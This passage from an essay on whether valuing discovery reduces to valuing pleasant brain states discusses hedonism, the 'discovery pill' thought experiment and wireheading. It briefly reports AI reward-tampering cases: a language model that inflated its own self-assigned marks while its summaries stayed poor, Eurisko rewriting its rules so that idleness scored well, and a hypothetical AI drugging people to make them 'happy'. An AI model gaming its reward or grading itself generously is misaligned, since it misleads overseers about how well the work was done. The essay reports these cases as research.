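# Does valuing understanding and exploration reduce to valuing pleasant brain states, and would that justify wireheading?

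## The discovery pill and the question it raises

Many people say they value finding things out for its own sake, and would want to know how the universe began even if nothing useful came of it. A familiar reply is that they really value the pleasant brain state that discovery happens to produce, and that anything else producing the same state would do just as well. If this is right, a drug or an electrode could in principle replace research, at least as far as the researcher's own satisfaction goes.

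In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on artificial intelligence and human reasoning, recounts a conversation with the futurist Greg Stock. Stock had predicted in a talk that pills simulating the joy of scientific discovery would soon replace the real joy. Yudkowsky told him afterwards that such pills were probably possible, but that he wouldn't voluntarily take them. Stock answered that the pills would be so much better that the real thing couldn't compete, and that taking them would be more fun than doing all the scientific work. Yudkowsky agreed that this was possible too, "so I'll make sure never to take them." Stock seemed surprised by this attitude, which surprised Yudkowsky in turn.

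This account is Yudkowsky's alone, and Stock might have stated his own view more carefully. Both men accepted that someone could make the pill and that it might be more fun than science. Stock thought this settled whether people would choose the pill or science, while Yudkowsky took it as a warning.

The discovery pill is an imagined drug that gives the full joy of having made a scientific discovery to someone who has made none. It is a thought experiment, like the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives its user a preferable simulated life. A reader who commented on the essay doubted that the pill could work, because the mind would look for its accomplishment and find nothing. The reader may be right about real drugs, but in the thought experiment the pill works by stipulation.

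Yudkowsky asks whether we should care about the sources of our happiness, such as discovery, for anything beyond the happiness they bring. This differs from asking whether different kinds of happiness share a common scale, or whether we care only about our own states of mind. Someone who thinks that only happiness counts can still deny that there is a common scale, and can still care about other people's happiness. For him, the reduction succeeds only if happiness is the only consequence that matters, so it fails if anything else matters at all, even if happiness is the most important consideration in every decision. He answers that discovery has its full value only when the discovery is real and a person takes joy in it. He says that he wouldn't value a screensaver making beautiful pictures in a closed room where nobody ever saw them, so he accepts that the joy matters, but he denies that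 it is enough.

The answer bears on wireheading, which means producing reward or pleasure directly, by electrode, drug or self-modification, without bringing about what normally produces it. The discovery pill is wireheading for one particular pleasure. If joy is all that anyone values in discovery, a scientist who turns down a safe and stronger source of the same joy seems to be making a mistake by her own standards. The same reasoning seems to apply to love and friendship, and one well-placed electrode might replace everything we value. If joy is only part of what she values in discovery, even a very pleasant pill leaves out the rest.

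Understanding and exploration are both about some part of the world, and people enjoy both. Understanding is a state someone reaches, as when a student sees why there are two high tides a day, while exploration is an activity that can go on for years without leading to understanding. Stock's remarks mix the two, since his pill imitates the joy of having discovered something and he compares it with the work of doing science.

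### Desires and what they are for

A desire is a state of someone's mind, and presumably of their brain. Its object is what the person wants. A thirsty hiker's desire is in her head, but the stream she wants to drink from is not. Knowledge has long been a standard example of such an object. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* quotes Bishop Joseph Butler, who in 1729 listed among human passions the desire "of esteem, or of being beloved, or of knowledge", all of which aim at something other than pleasure.

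An intrinsic desire is a desire for something for its own sake, while an instrumental desire is for something because of what it leads to. The encyclopedia uses the terms "basic" and "non-basic" for the same distinction. A desire is basic if a person has it independently of any thought about what else its object might bring about. Forum writers, including Yudkowsky, call the object of an intrinsic desire a terminal value.

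In Yudkowsky's example, he gets a headache while writing a blog post and takes an ibuprofen. He wants the tablet only for its effect, but he wants relief from the headache for its own sake, and presumably also so that he can keep writing. A person can therefore want the same thing both intrinsically and instrumentally. Someone who wants to understand the tides because understanding is pleasant may also want to understand them for its own sake.

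### Pleasure, positive affect and reward

Philosophers in this debate use "pleasure" very broadly. The encyclopedia's list ranges from contentment and relief to ecstasy and Schadenfreude, so a physicist's quiet satisfaction at a tidy proof is a pleasure, just as a sugar rush is. "Positive affect" is a psychologist's term for any pleasant feeling. It is useful here because it includes the pleasant feeling of thinking about something one wants. A child who spends the week before her birthday happily imagining the party has positive affect all week, even though the party she wants hasn't happened yet.

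What the pill would have to do depends partly on what pleasure is, which philosophers dispute. Phenomenalists, who seem to include Jeremy Bentham, think that pleasure is a certain kind of feel. Intentionalists such as Franz Brentano think that pleasure is always directed at something, as delight in a fine day is directed at the day. If the phenomenalists are right, the pill needs only to produce the right feel. If the intentionalists are right, it has to produce delight in something, and it is unclear what that would be, since there has been no discovery.

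A reward signal is a quantity in a brain or a machine that strengthens the behaviour preceding it, whether or not anyone feels it. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) trained small language models to write one-sentence summaries of news articles and then mark their own work. In one arrangement, the model's own mark served as the reward. This strengthened generous marking in one of the models, whose marks rose to about 0.95 out of 1 while the quality of its summaries, scored separately, stayed at about 0.05. When the separate score was the reward instead, quality reached about 0.20.

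The model in that story need not have enjoyed its high marks. Yampolskiy (2014), in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, warns against equating this sort of behaviour with human pleasure-seeking, since he knows of no way to make a computer feel pleasure or pain as people do. Reward and pleasure may be separable in people too. LessWrong's entry on wireheading mentions some evidence of this, and adds that most forms of wireheading proposed so far might only drive a person to keep going, without making her happy.

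### Two hedonisms

Psychological hedonists claim that people ultimately want only their own pleasure and the absence of their own pain. Value hedonists claim that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain is bad in itself, whatever people want. For a value hedonist, knowledge matters only because of the pleasure of having it or the pleasure it leads to.

Bentham asserted both value hedonism and psychological hedonism in the opening sentences of *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*. Nature, he wrote, has placed mankind under "two sovereign masters, pain, and pleasure", and it is for them alone to point out "what we ought to do" and to determine "what we shall do". The first claim is value hedonism. The second is a strong form of psychological hedonism, on which pleasure and pain determine our actions. On a more modest version, they supply all our motives but don't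 always determine what we do. This leaves room for people who are too weak-willed to act on the prospect of pleasure, and for people whose pursuit of pleasure gets them less of it. The modest version also allows that we often misjudge what will bring pleasure. A man who steps under a shower expecting pleasant warmth and gets scalded was still seeking the warmth.

A person can accept either of the two claims and reject the other, though Bentham's phrasing makes them sound like one. A preacher might believe that all human beings, himself included, only ever seek pleasure, and find this sad because he thinks their true good is to know God. He is a psychological hedonist who rejects value hedonism. A doctor might believe that only pleasure is ultimately good, but have patients who keep wanting other things for their own sake, such as revenge, or the truth about a dead parent, which they expect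 to hurt. She is a value hedonist who thinks psychological hedonism is plainly false. If the discovery pill were offered to the public, the preacher would expect people to line up for it and would deplore that. The doctor might well recommend the pill, provided that nobody else lost by it, but she would expect some people to refuse.

A difference like this may explain the surprise on both sides after Stock's talk. Stock was predicting what people would do once the pills were good enough. Yudkowsky was asking what we should care about, and when he said "I wouldn't", he was reporting what he himself wants.

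### Where the word "wireheading" comes from

The idea of wireheading goes back to the 1950s, when James Olds and Peter Milner fitted rats with brain electrodes, and it reached a wider public through science fiction. In Larry Niven's *Death by Ecstasy* (1969), set in 2123, the police find an asteroid miner dead and grinning in an armchair in a Los Angeles apartment. A cord runs from the wall socket to a black cylinder sticking out of the top of his head, "a droud, a current addict's transformer." He has apparently starved to death with the current on.

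It is doubtful that Niven coined "wirehead" in that story, though he often gets the credit. In *Origin of "Wirehead"?*, a thread on the Straight Dope message board, one reader reports browsing the text and finding "current addiction" but not "wirehead". The same reader found the word in Niven's 1973 story "The Defenseless Dead". Another contributor traces it to William Burroughs's *Naked Lunch* (1959). These are readers' recollections and prove little about who used the word first, but they are reason enough not to repeat the 1969 date as fact.

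Applied to people, "wireheading" in the narrow sense means electrical stimulation of the brain's reward centres. Yampolskiy also counts the use of drugs, caffeine and alcohol and, on a still looser definition, forging banknotes and students breaking into the school computer to change their grades. LessWrong's entry extends the word to any method of maximising a good feeling that "fails to realize what we value", and speaks of "counterfeit utility". That wording assumes that we value more than the good feeling, since otherwise nothing about it would be counterfeit. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, is more careful. It describes wireheading as reaching into an agent's head and turning up the counter that registers how satisfied the agent is, while its goals in the world go unmet. It adds that doing this to people would leave out much of what makes life worth living, but concedes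 in a footnote that some pure hedonists would disagree. Its example is a powerful AI that is told to make humans happy and might pump them full of heroin, whereas a person could at least refuse Stock's pill.

The second use of "wireheading" is for machines that tamper with their own reward. Writers on AI were using the word by 2001, when Yudkowsky titled a section of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* "Wireheading 2". *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) lists the rats as a real case beside hypothetical artificial agents that rewrite their own reward functions. An earlier example of the behaviour is Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat built in the late 1970s to make interesting discoveries in many fields. Eurisko could alter its own rules and goals. Some mornings Lenat found it "dead" because it had changed its rules so that making no errors counted for as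 much as making productive discoveries, and it could avoid errors by doing nothing all night.

An experiment in *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) comes closer still to the discovery pill. Metoyer trained agents by trial and error to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid world. Each agent also had three artificial "needs" and earned extra reward for relieving them. It could relieve one of them by seeing views that it had not yet seen in that attempt. Metoyer then added an action that reset all the needs at once, without any exploring. With that action available, 2 of 80 training runs learned the task; without it, 71 of 80 did. An agent could earn at most 0.75 from relief in one attempt, and on every layout that Metoyer checked, some route to the goal earned more than that. The best strategy was to use the reset once or twice and then open the door. Most of the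 agents never learned this strategy and their behaviour stayed close to random, so the result doesn't show that they preferred the easy satisfaction.

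## Four different claims that values reduce to brain states

Someone who thinks that the discovery pill would give a scientist everything she wants from science can argue for it in four steps:

1. All valuing happens in the brain.
2. To value a thing is to have positive affect towards it.
3. So what a person values is the positive affect.
4. So discovery matters to her only as a means to positive affect.

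Anyone who thinks that minds depend on brains will accept that valuing happens in brains. Philosophers disagree about whether valuing consists in positive affect, but some defend the idea in detail. Even if they are right, step 3 doesn't follow, because we can know exactly what someone's valuing consists in without knowing what she values. For example, an astronomer wants to know how old the universe is and has a warm feeling about knowing it. The feeling is in her head, but the age of the universe, like the hiker's stream, is not.

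The astronomer's belief that the universe is more than thirteen billion years old is also a state of her brain, but it is a belief about the universe, not about her neurons.

Step 3 is also a problem for hedonists, who think that pleasure is what we value. Suppose a man values the pleasure of a hot bath, and his valuing it consists in a good feeling about that pleasure. If people only ever value the feeling in which their valuing consists, then he values this further feeling, and the pleasure of the bath is only a means to it. If he values the further feeling too, the same reasoning makes it a means to another, and so on without end. A hedonist therefore has to accept that people sometimes value something other than the feeling in which their valuing consists. He then needs a separate reason to think that this is always pleasure.

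### Realisation, origin, object and worth

People who say that values reduce to brain states may mean any of four things. The realisation claim is that valuing something is a state of the brain. The origin claim is that people came to value what they value because it gave them pleasure. The object claim, or psychological hedonism, is that pleasure is what people ultimately want. The philosopher Carolyn Morillo has defended a version on which people ultimately want a reward event in the brain. The worth claim, or value hedonism, is that only pleasure is good in itself.

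Suppose that all four claims are true of the astronomer. Her wish to know the age of the universe is then a pattern of activity in her brain. She has the wish because finding things out felt good when she was a child. When she books time on a telescope, she is ultimately after a good feeling. And finding out the age of the universe is good only to the extent that it gives her or somebody else pleasure, at the time or later.

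The argument for the pill depends on the object claim. If pleasure is the only thing the astronomer ultimately wants, then she wants discovery only as a means to it. But the argument starts from the realisation claim, which is true of her whatever she wants, because desires for knowledge, revenge and pleasure are all brain states.

The origin claim doesn't imply the object claim either, because what people want can change. *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire* (Heathwood, 2006) discusses a case from the philosopher Fred Feldman, in which a scientist makes himself dizzy in order to study dizziness. At first he wants the feeling only because he wants to understand it. Over time he loses interest in the research but keeps spinning, because he has come to want the dizziness for its own sake. Presumably the change can also go the other way, from wanting a pleasant sensation to wanting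 to understand something. The astronomer may have started looking at stars for the thrill and now want to know about them. The philosopher Justin Garson has used this difference to separate two kinds of psychological hedonism.

A hedonist might reply that her interest in astronomy would die if the thrill stopped for good. Perhaps it would, but that wouldn't show that she studies astronomy for the thrill, because something can sustain a desire without being what the desire is for. She would also lose interest if she stopped sleeping, and nobody infers from this that she studies astronomy for the sake of sleep.

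The object claim and the worth claim are also independent, as the preacher and the doctor showed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument from people's beliefs about what is good to a conclusion about their motives. The first premise is that each of us always tries to get as much as possible of what we take to be our own good. The second is that each of us takes our own good to be pleasure. The conclusion is that each of us always tries to get pleasure. Both premises are doubtful. Soldiers and parents seem to be counterexamples to the first. The second implies that a scientist who thinks knowledge is part of a good life, pleasant or not, is mistaken about her own beliefs.

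### Butler's stone

The object claim might still be true, even though the argument from brains doesn't establish it. Bishop Butler thought he could refute it by looking at where pleasure comes from. He argued that people couldn't get delight "from eating food more than from swallowing a stone" unless they already had an appetite for food, so the pleasure depends on a desire for something other than pleasure.

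Discovery seems to fit this well. A mathematician has wanted for years to know whether a conjecture is true, and she is overjoyed when a colleague proves it. Her brother, who has never wondered about it, hears the news and feels nothing. The natural explanation is that she wanted to know and he didn't. If so, her joy depended on her already wanting to know, which may seem to show that she didn't want the knowledge for the sake of the joy.

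Sober (1992) objects that Butler's premises concern what people want, while hedonism concerns why they want it. The mathematician may want to know whether the conjecture is true, and feel joy at finding out because she wanted to know. But she may have come to want this knowledge because she expected the joy. Tilley (2018) explains in *Butler's Stone* that, according to this objection, the pleasure comes after the desire, but an expectation of pleasure may come before the desire and produce it.

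The Scottish judge Lord Kames tried to rule this out in 1751. He argued that doing a kind deed won't gratify me unless I already want to do it, so I can't expect gratification from it until I have the desire. Tilley answers that people can expect pleasure from something they don't yet want, for instance because they trust somebody's word or because it resembles things that have pleased them before. A teacher might tell a bored student that she is going to love number theory. She believes him, and expecting to enjoy the subject makes her curious about it. Her curiosity then makes the theorems enjoyable.

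Tilley also tries to repair Kames's argument by suggesting that people might expect pleasure before they have the desire, but can't have strong evidence that the pleasure will come until they have it. This fails as well, because a student who has loved every branch of mathematics she has tried has strong evidence that she will love the next one before she has any desire to know what is in it.

The hedonist has a good reply to Butler, so the stone example doesn't refute hedonism, but the example does weaken a popular argument for hedonism. People notice that satisfaction regularly follows when they get what they want, and they infer that what they really wanted was the satisfaction. Tilley argues that this conclusion doesn't follow deductively, and that Butler's premise, if true, also blocks a more tempting non-deductive inference. If the mathematician feels joy because she has learned what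 she wanted to learn, her desire to learn is enough to explain the joy, and we don't need to suppose that she also had a hidden desire for joy.

Butler's premise covers only some pleasures, though. Tilley mentions cool breezes and colourful sunsets, which people enjoy without having wanted them beforehand. Some discoveries are like this. Someone who happens to read that an octopus has three hearts may be delighted without ever having wondered how many it had.

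A more extreme hedonist would say that every desire is directly a desire for pleasure, so "I want to know whether the conjecture is true" is loose talk for "I want the pleasure I connect with knowing whether it is true". Butler can't refute this hedonist without begging the question, because the hedonist will read "desire to know" the same way wherever it occurs in Butler's argument. But the hedonist has given no reason for this reading, and Tilley reports that clear published endorsements of the view are hard, perhaps impossible, to find.

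### Pleasant thoughts and thoughts of pleasure

In 1903, G. E. Moore thought that psychological hedonists confused two ways pleasure can enter into a desire. In his example, the thought of drinking a glass of port pleases him, and that pleasure helps make him want the port. He already has the pleasure before he touches the glass, but he wants the port, which he doesn't have yet. Moore therefore distinguished a pleasant thought from the thought of a pleasure. He was willing to grant that a pleasant thought helps cause every desire, but he thought pleasure is the object of a desire only when the person is thinking of getting pleasure.

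The astronomer's case looks the same. The thought of knowing the age of the universe pleases her, and this may be part of why she gets up at three in the morning. But she is thinking about the universe, and may not be thinking about her future feelings at all.

A hedonist can reply that the thought is pleasant only because it is really a thought of pleasure. If Moore imagined drinking the port with a numb tongue, or the astronomer imagined learning the age of the universe and feeling nothing, the prospect would probably be much less appealing. The hedonist can say that the appeal came from the expected pleasure.

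This is a fair reply, but it establishes less than he needs. If the prospect of joyless knowledge attracts her less, then joy is part of what she wants. To show that joy is all she wants, he would have to show that the prospect of joy without knowledge attracts her just as much as the prospect of both. Yudkowsky sets this standard in *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, where happiness has to be the only end. Yudkowsky credits the point to a paper by Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson, though he can't remember which one. A light bulb always gives off some heat, and someone who buys one for a cold room may be glad of the heat but still want the light. We can find out whether the buyer wants the light by seeing what they would pay for a heater that gives none.

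The hedonist's best reply is an appeal to simplicity. Everyone agrees that people sometimes act for pleasure, so if he can explain the remaining cases the same way, we shouldn't add other kinds of motive. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, people are also sometimes moved to improve themselves, to survive or to live with integrity, and a determined theorist could describe every action in any of those terms. He could also use curiosity, and say that someone eats a mango to find out what this one tastes like. That theory is as simple as hedonism, and nobody believes it. Simplicity counts in favour of a theory when the theory also fits the cases better than its rivals do, and the two sides disagree about whether hedonism does.

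A hedonist could make the weaker claim that people usually want pleasure, or that pleasure outweighs their other wants whenever much of it is at stake. This may well be true, but an astronomer could still want knowledge for its own sake.

### The mother and the truck

Yudkowsky's *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007) contains an imaginary exchange with a philosopher who believes that people care only about their own states of mind. A mother says she cares about her son's welfare. The philosopher answers that she really wants to believe he is doing well, because this belief makes her happy. Yudkowsky asks about a mother who dies pushing her son out of the path of a truck. The philosopher replies that she still did it "because of the feeling of importance she attached to that decision."

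Yudkowsky thinks that the philosopher has changed the subject, and he uses a simple model of decision-making to show how. In the model, each possible outcome has a utility, which is a number for how much the person values it. Each action has an expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each one multiplied by the probability that the action will lead to it:

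EU(A) = Σ U(O) × P(O | A)

In his example, a woman has pneumonia and her sibling can give her penicillin. Her survival has utility 1 and her death 0. She has a 90% chance of living with penicillin and a 30% chance without it, so giving her the drug has an expected utility of 0.9 and withholding it has 0.3. The sibling therefore gives her the drug.

The same model can describe a choice between research and the discovery pill. Suppose a year of research has a 30% chance of producing both a real discovery and the joy of making it, and otherwise produces neither, while the pill always produces the joy but never a discovery. Anna cares only about joy, so she gives utility 1 to any outcome that includes it. Her expected utility is 0.3 for research and 1 for the pill. Beth cares only about actual discovery, so hers is 0.3 for research and 0 for the pill. Anna therefore takes the pill and Beth does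 research, each choosing the action with the highest expected utility for her. It is true that Beth does research only because she rates it highest, but the same is true of Anna and the pill, so this doesn't tell us whether Beth wants joy or discovery.

The philosopher's reply about the mother has this fault. He began with a claim about outcomes, that she is indifferent between any two futures in which her state of mind is the same. When the truck made this hard to believe, he switched to a claim about how much weight she gave to an action. She would have given that action great weight if she cared only about her son.

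Yudkowsky adds that the mother has to represent her son's survival in her head to bring it about, but her goal is his survival, not the representation. To aim at her own belief, she would have to picture herself believing that he is alive and value that picture.

A better reply for the hedonist concerns the outcome the mother wanted. She may have foreseen a lifetime of unbearable grief and chosen to avoid it, or she may have acted for a moment's pleasure in her own heroism. The encyclopedia reports stories of the second kind about soldiers who die for their comrades. Both stories are at least claims about what she was after, so they don't make the mistake in Yudkowsky's example, but being able to tell them gives us no reason to believe them. We can also check a consequence of the grief story against what parents say. If the mother only wanted to avoid grief, a drug that made her forget she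 had ever had a son would suit her just as well as his survival, and better if it let her live.

Yudkowsky acknowledges that his model is an idealisation. It shows that caring about something outside one's own mind is coherent and that a brain could work that way, but it can't show that any actual mother or scientist is built like that.

### Choosing what is pleasant to think about

A hedonist who likes the philosopher's second answer can put it more carefully by saying that people always choose the option whose anticipation pleases them most. John Stuart Mill came close to this when he wrote that nobody can desire anything "except in proportion as the idea of it is pleasant".

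Suppose the rule is true, and the astronomer finds the thought of a week at the telescope more pleasant than the thought of a week on discovery pills. The rule then predicts that she will choose the telescope, even if she is sure the pills would feel better once she had taken them. Yudkowsky's refusal of Stock's pill also fits the rule, since the thought of taking it evidently put him off. Under this rule, a person who most enjoys the thought of really knowing something will pursue real knowledge, so the rule does not support the hedonist's object claim.

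The pleasure of anticipation doesn't seem to explain why the astronomer gets out of her chair. She already has that pleasure while she imagines the telescope, and the actual telescope is cold and needs repairs, so if she wanted anticipation, she ought to stay at home and daydream. Some people do enjoy wishes this way, such as the encyclopedia's example of a fan who gets pleasure from wanting to be a vampire or a hobbit, though he never will be. But the astronomer goes out into the cold, so she must be hoping to get something there that she can't get from the daydream.

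The rule may be wrong even about what causes choices. A woman with a letter containing her biopsy results may dread both opening it and leaving it shut. The hedonist will say that she opens it because the suspense is worse, and often he will be right. Some people put such a letter in a drawer, also to spare themselves. But someone might find the thought of knowing worse than the thought of not knowing, and open the letter anyway because she wants the truth. If such people exist, the rule is false, and we would have to ask them how they felt to find out.

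### Desire as pleasure in imagining

Declan Smithies gives the second premise of the argument for the pill, that valuing consists in positive affect, about as good a defence as it could have. *A Hedonic Theory of Desire* starts from Galen Strawson's idea that to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleased when you believe you have got it. This idea has trouble with desires that disappear once you learn whether they will be satisfied. Smithies imagines a woman, Charlotte, who wants to watch a game of bossaball again, but only as long as she doesn't know whether she will ever have the chance. Once she finds out either way, she loses interest. So she wants to see the game but isn't disposed to be pleased on learning that she will. Some people may feel this way about unsolved problems.

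Smithies's remedy is to define desire by what people feel when they imagine something. On this account, to desire that something be so is to be disposed to feel pleasure in what you imagine when you imagine that it is so, or displeasure when you imagine that it isn't. The stronger the desire, the greater the pleasure. Charlotte has the desire because she enjoys the thought of the game. Helena in *A Midsummer Night's Dream* wants Demetrius to love her. She is miserable because he doesn't, but she takes pleasure in the love she imagines, so her longing is bittersweet.

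The pleasure has to be in the thing imagined. If a quirk of your nerves made your toes tingle pleasantly whenever you imagined rain, that wouldn't make you want it to rain. And you can enjoy imagining the events of a horror film without taking pleasure in the events themselves, since you may just be enjoying the mild fright.

One of Smithies's arguments for the theory uses Warren Quinn's example of a man who turns on every radio he sees turned off. The man doesn't want to hear anything. He is just in a state that makes him turn radios on. Quinn thinks this state gives him no reason to do so, and Smithies explains that this is because the man takes no pleasure in the thought of the radios being on. On this theory, someone who looked things up all day in the same way, with no interest in the answers, wouldn't count as curious.

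If Smithies is right, every desire involves a disposition to feel pleasure or displeasure. Michael Smith had objected that such a theory commits its defenders to psychological hedonism, but Smithies replies that it doesn't. Parents can take pleasure in caring for their children without doing it for the sake of the pleasure. Similarly, the astronomer's desire may consist in her disposition to enjoy the thought of knowing the age of the universe, but what she desires is still to know its age. So even the best version of premise 2 doesn't support step 3.

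The theory also counts against the idea that people always choose what is most pleasant to imagine. Feldman describes a Kantian who does his duty but gets no pleasure from it or from the thought of it. Smithies answers that if the man also takes no displeasure in the thought of failing in his duty, he has no desire to do it and does it because he believes it is right. A chemist might finish a dreary series of safety tests in the same way. Many philosophers hold that every action comes from some desire, so they will think she must have wanted to finish the tests. Smithies has to reject their view to keep his own.

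### Pleasure as a kind of wanting

Heathwood reverses the explanation and tries to explain pleasure in terms of desire. The pressure of a massage, the warmth of the sun and the smell of fresh bread have no single feeling in common, but he argues that they are all pleasures because the person having them wants to be having them. More exactly, a sensation is a sensory pleasure at a given time if and only if the person wants, at that time and for its own sake, that very sensation to be occurring.

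Each part of the definition deals with a counterexample. A man who cleans a cut with rubbing alcohol wants to feel the sting because it's a sign that the alcohol is working. The sting isn't a pleasure, so the definition counts only sensations that a person wants for their own sake. Another man, who loved Froot Loops as a child, longs to taste them again, buys a box and finds them disgustingly sweet. He wanted that kind of taste beforehand, but he doesn't want this particular taste now that he has it. The definition therefore requires a present desire for the particular sensation the person is having.

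An obvious objection is that we want pleasant sensations because they are pleasant, and Heathwood seems to have this backwards. He replies that we do want them for that reason in one sense. Before I drink a beer, I want the taste because I expect it to be pleasant, which means I expect to want it while I am having it. Once I am drinking, however, the taste is pleasant because I want it. He admits that this is the less intuitive answer, but thinks it is worth accepting for what the theory explains.

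If Heathwood is right, pleasure can't be the object of every desire. He says that a person can have a desire without having any pleasure. He also holds that a sensory pleasure is a sensation that somebody wants. If every desire were for pleasure as such, a sunbather would want a sensation that she wants, which doesn't tell us which sensation it is. She must therefore have a desire that is simply for the warmth.

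Heathwood's theory covers only sensations, and the joy of discovery may not be one. He separates sensory pleasure from being pleased that something is so. He says he is pleased that the Red Sox won the World Series, though he feels no pleasant sensations as he writes. He would like to reduce this second kind of pleasure to desire as well. On his proposal, as Smithies reports it, to be pleased that something is so is to want it to be so while believing that it is. Smithies doubts this because of depression. A depressed scientist may learn the answer she has wanted for years, know that she has learned it, still want to have learned it, and feel nothing. If Smithies is right about such cases, pleasure is more than a satisfied desire. They are also awkward for hedonists, because the scientist seems to have got what she wanted without feeling pleasure.

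Heathwood tests whether a desire is intrinsic by asking the person for a reason. If she can give one that isn't circular, she probably doesn't want the thing for its own sake. Wayne Sumner had imagined someone who wants to feel pins and needles because the sensation is interesting, and Heathwood replies that this person wants the sensation only because she wants something interesting. Many people would give the same reason for wanting to understand the tides, so by his test that desire wouldn't be intrinsic either. But it would then rest on a desire for what is interesting, and the hedonist would still have to show that people want interesting things only for the pleasure they give.

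### When nothing could count against hedonism

Heathwood thinks that most psychological hedonists mean their view as a claim about human beings that psychologists could test, not as a necessary truth. If he is right, some possible behaviour must count against it. One example seems to be a scientist who refuses the discovery pill while believing that it would give her more pleasure than her work.

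Hedonists sometimes defend their view by inferring the pleasure from the choice itself. Henry Sidgwick objected in *Methods of Ethics* (seventh edition, 1907) that if "pleasant" merely means whatever attracts the will, then it is true but tautological that we desire what is pleasant. A reader who commented on *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* openly argues this way, saying that every chain of reasons has to stop somewhere and that "as a conceptual convention the final reason must be happiness." Anyone may adopt that convention, but we learn nothing from it about the astronomer, whose final reason may be that she wants to know how old the universe is. The convention also makes the pill harder to recommend, because if whatever she chooses is by definition what pleases her more, then turning the pill down is the more pleasant option.

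To test the claim, we need a way to tell how much pleasure a person expects that doesn't rely on what she chooses. We could ask her before she knows what the choice will be. If she then turns down the option she expects to enjoy more, the hedonist can offer further explanations. Perhaps she doubts that the pill works, or would be miserable knowing that her discoveries were fake. These are reasonable suggestions, and we can test each one, for instance by changing the offer so that she won't remember it. Yudkowsky says he would refuse to enter a simulated world even if he could take a pill to forget that it was simulated. The hedonist might answer that he dreads the prospect now, while he still knows. But this only explains his refusal by his present feelings about a false life, and we would expect those feelings in someone who wants a real one.

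Yudkowsky's statement about an imaginary offer is weak evidence, and better evidence will be hard to get. According to the encyclopedia, it would be a serious challenge even to design a study that could separate what people want for its own sake from what they want for its effects.

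## Feeling that one has discovered something and having discovered it

Felt discovery is the experience of having found something out, whether or not one has. A scientist on the discovery pill has this experience. Actual discovery is coming to know or understand something true that one did not know before. It doesn't have to be new to other people. A student who works out for herself why there are two high tides a day has made an actual discovery, even though the explanation is in her textbook.

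Suppose an astronomer sees a star dim slightly every eleven days and correctly concludes, on excellent evidence, that a planet is passing in front of it. In another galaxy, an astronomer with an identical brain sees an identical dimming and draws the same conclusion about her own star. She is wrong, because the dimming comes from two fainter background stars that eclipse each other. Only the first astronomer knows that her star has a planet, since the second astronomer's star has none. They are equally pleased, and examining their brains would not show which of them had made the discovery.

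Philosophers call knowing a factive state, meaning that a person can know something only if it is true. Believing and being certain aren't factive. People who say that the ancients "knew" the sun went round the earth will usually admit, if pressed, that the ancients only thought they knew it. So a brain state alone can't guarantee knowledge of anything outside the brain.

Understanding seems to be factive too. If the student understands why there are two high tides, there must really be two, and the moon's gravity must produce them in roughly the way she thinks. The philosopher Catherine Elgin argues that understanding can involve more falsehood than this, since physicists understand real gases partly through an "ideal gas" that doesn't exist. But Elgin still requires the physicists' account to be judged against the facts about real gases, and someone who takes the pill can feel enlightened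 without any such account.

Mathematics may be an exception. A true theorem couldn't have been false, so if a drug rearranged a mathematician's brain so that she could follow and check every step of a valid proof, her brain state might be enough for her to know the theorem. But unlike Stock's pill, which gives only the joy, this drug would also give her the knowledge. A reader commenting on *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* says that real drugs sometimes lead people to true insights they wouldn't have had sober, which would make taking those drugs an unusual way of doing research.

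### Whether knowing is a mental state

On a traditional view, the mental part of knowing is believing, and the rest depends on whether the belief is true and how the person came to hold it. The two astronomers are then in the same mental state, though only one of them is right about her star. In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Timothy Williamson argues instead that knowing is itself a mental state. In one of his examples, a burglar spends all night ransacking a house because he knows there is a diamond in it. If he had merely believed this, and only because he thought the diamond was under the bed, he would have looked there and gone home. Williamson concludes that knowledge explains the burglar's persistence better than true belief does. Defenders of the traditional view can answer that a burglar with the same evidence and confidence would have searched just as long in a house with no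 diamond.

Stock's pill doesn't produce knowledge on either view. If the traditional view is right, knowing the age of the universe takes more than a state of mind. If Williamson is right, it is a state of mind, but one that depends on the universe as well as the brain. A scientist who agreed with him could say that she values only her own mental states and still turn down the pill, because knowing is one of the states she values.

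### Joy and discovery in four combinations

Discovery and joy usually come together, but all four combinations occur.

| | Joy felt | No joy felt |
|---|---|---|
| **Discovery made** | Johannes Kepler finds the law relating a planet's distance from the sun to the length of its year (1618) | Albert Michelson and Edward Morley find no sign of the "ether wind" they were looking for (1887) |
| **No discovery made** | Kepler explains the spacing of the planets by the five regular solids (1595) | A chemist's reaction fails, and she can't tell why |

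Kepler was delighted by a mistaken idea as well as by a correct one. In 1595 he thought he had discovered why there are six planets and why they are spaced as they are. He believed that the five regular solids, such as the cube, would fit between the six planetary spheres if nested in the right order. He wrote that he could never put into words how much pleasure the idea gave him. But there are more than six planets, and their spacing has nothing to do with the solids. His third law, which he found in 1618, is very nearly correct, and when he saw that it fitted the observations he thought at first that he was dreaming.

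Michelson and Morley expected their apparatus to detect the earth's motion through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. It detected almost nothing, and Michelson was disappointed, but they had learned something important about light. The depressed scientist who finally gets her answer and feels nothing has also made a discovery without the feeling of discovery.

Someone on the discovery pill feels they have made a discovery when they haven't, as Kepler did in 1595, though Kepler was at least trying to find out about the planets.

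### False feelings of understanding

Most people would say they understand how a refrigerator works, but Waytz (2017), in *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, predicts that they would fall silent or stammer if asked to explain it in detail. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this illusion in 2002. In their first experiment, 16 graduate students rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood devices such as zips, flush toilets and helicopters. Their ratings fell after they wrote the fullest explanations they could. The ratings fell further after the students were asked a question they could have answered if they had really understood the device, such as how a helicopter goes from hovering to flying forwards.

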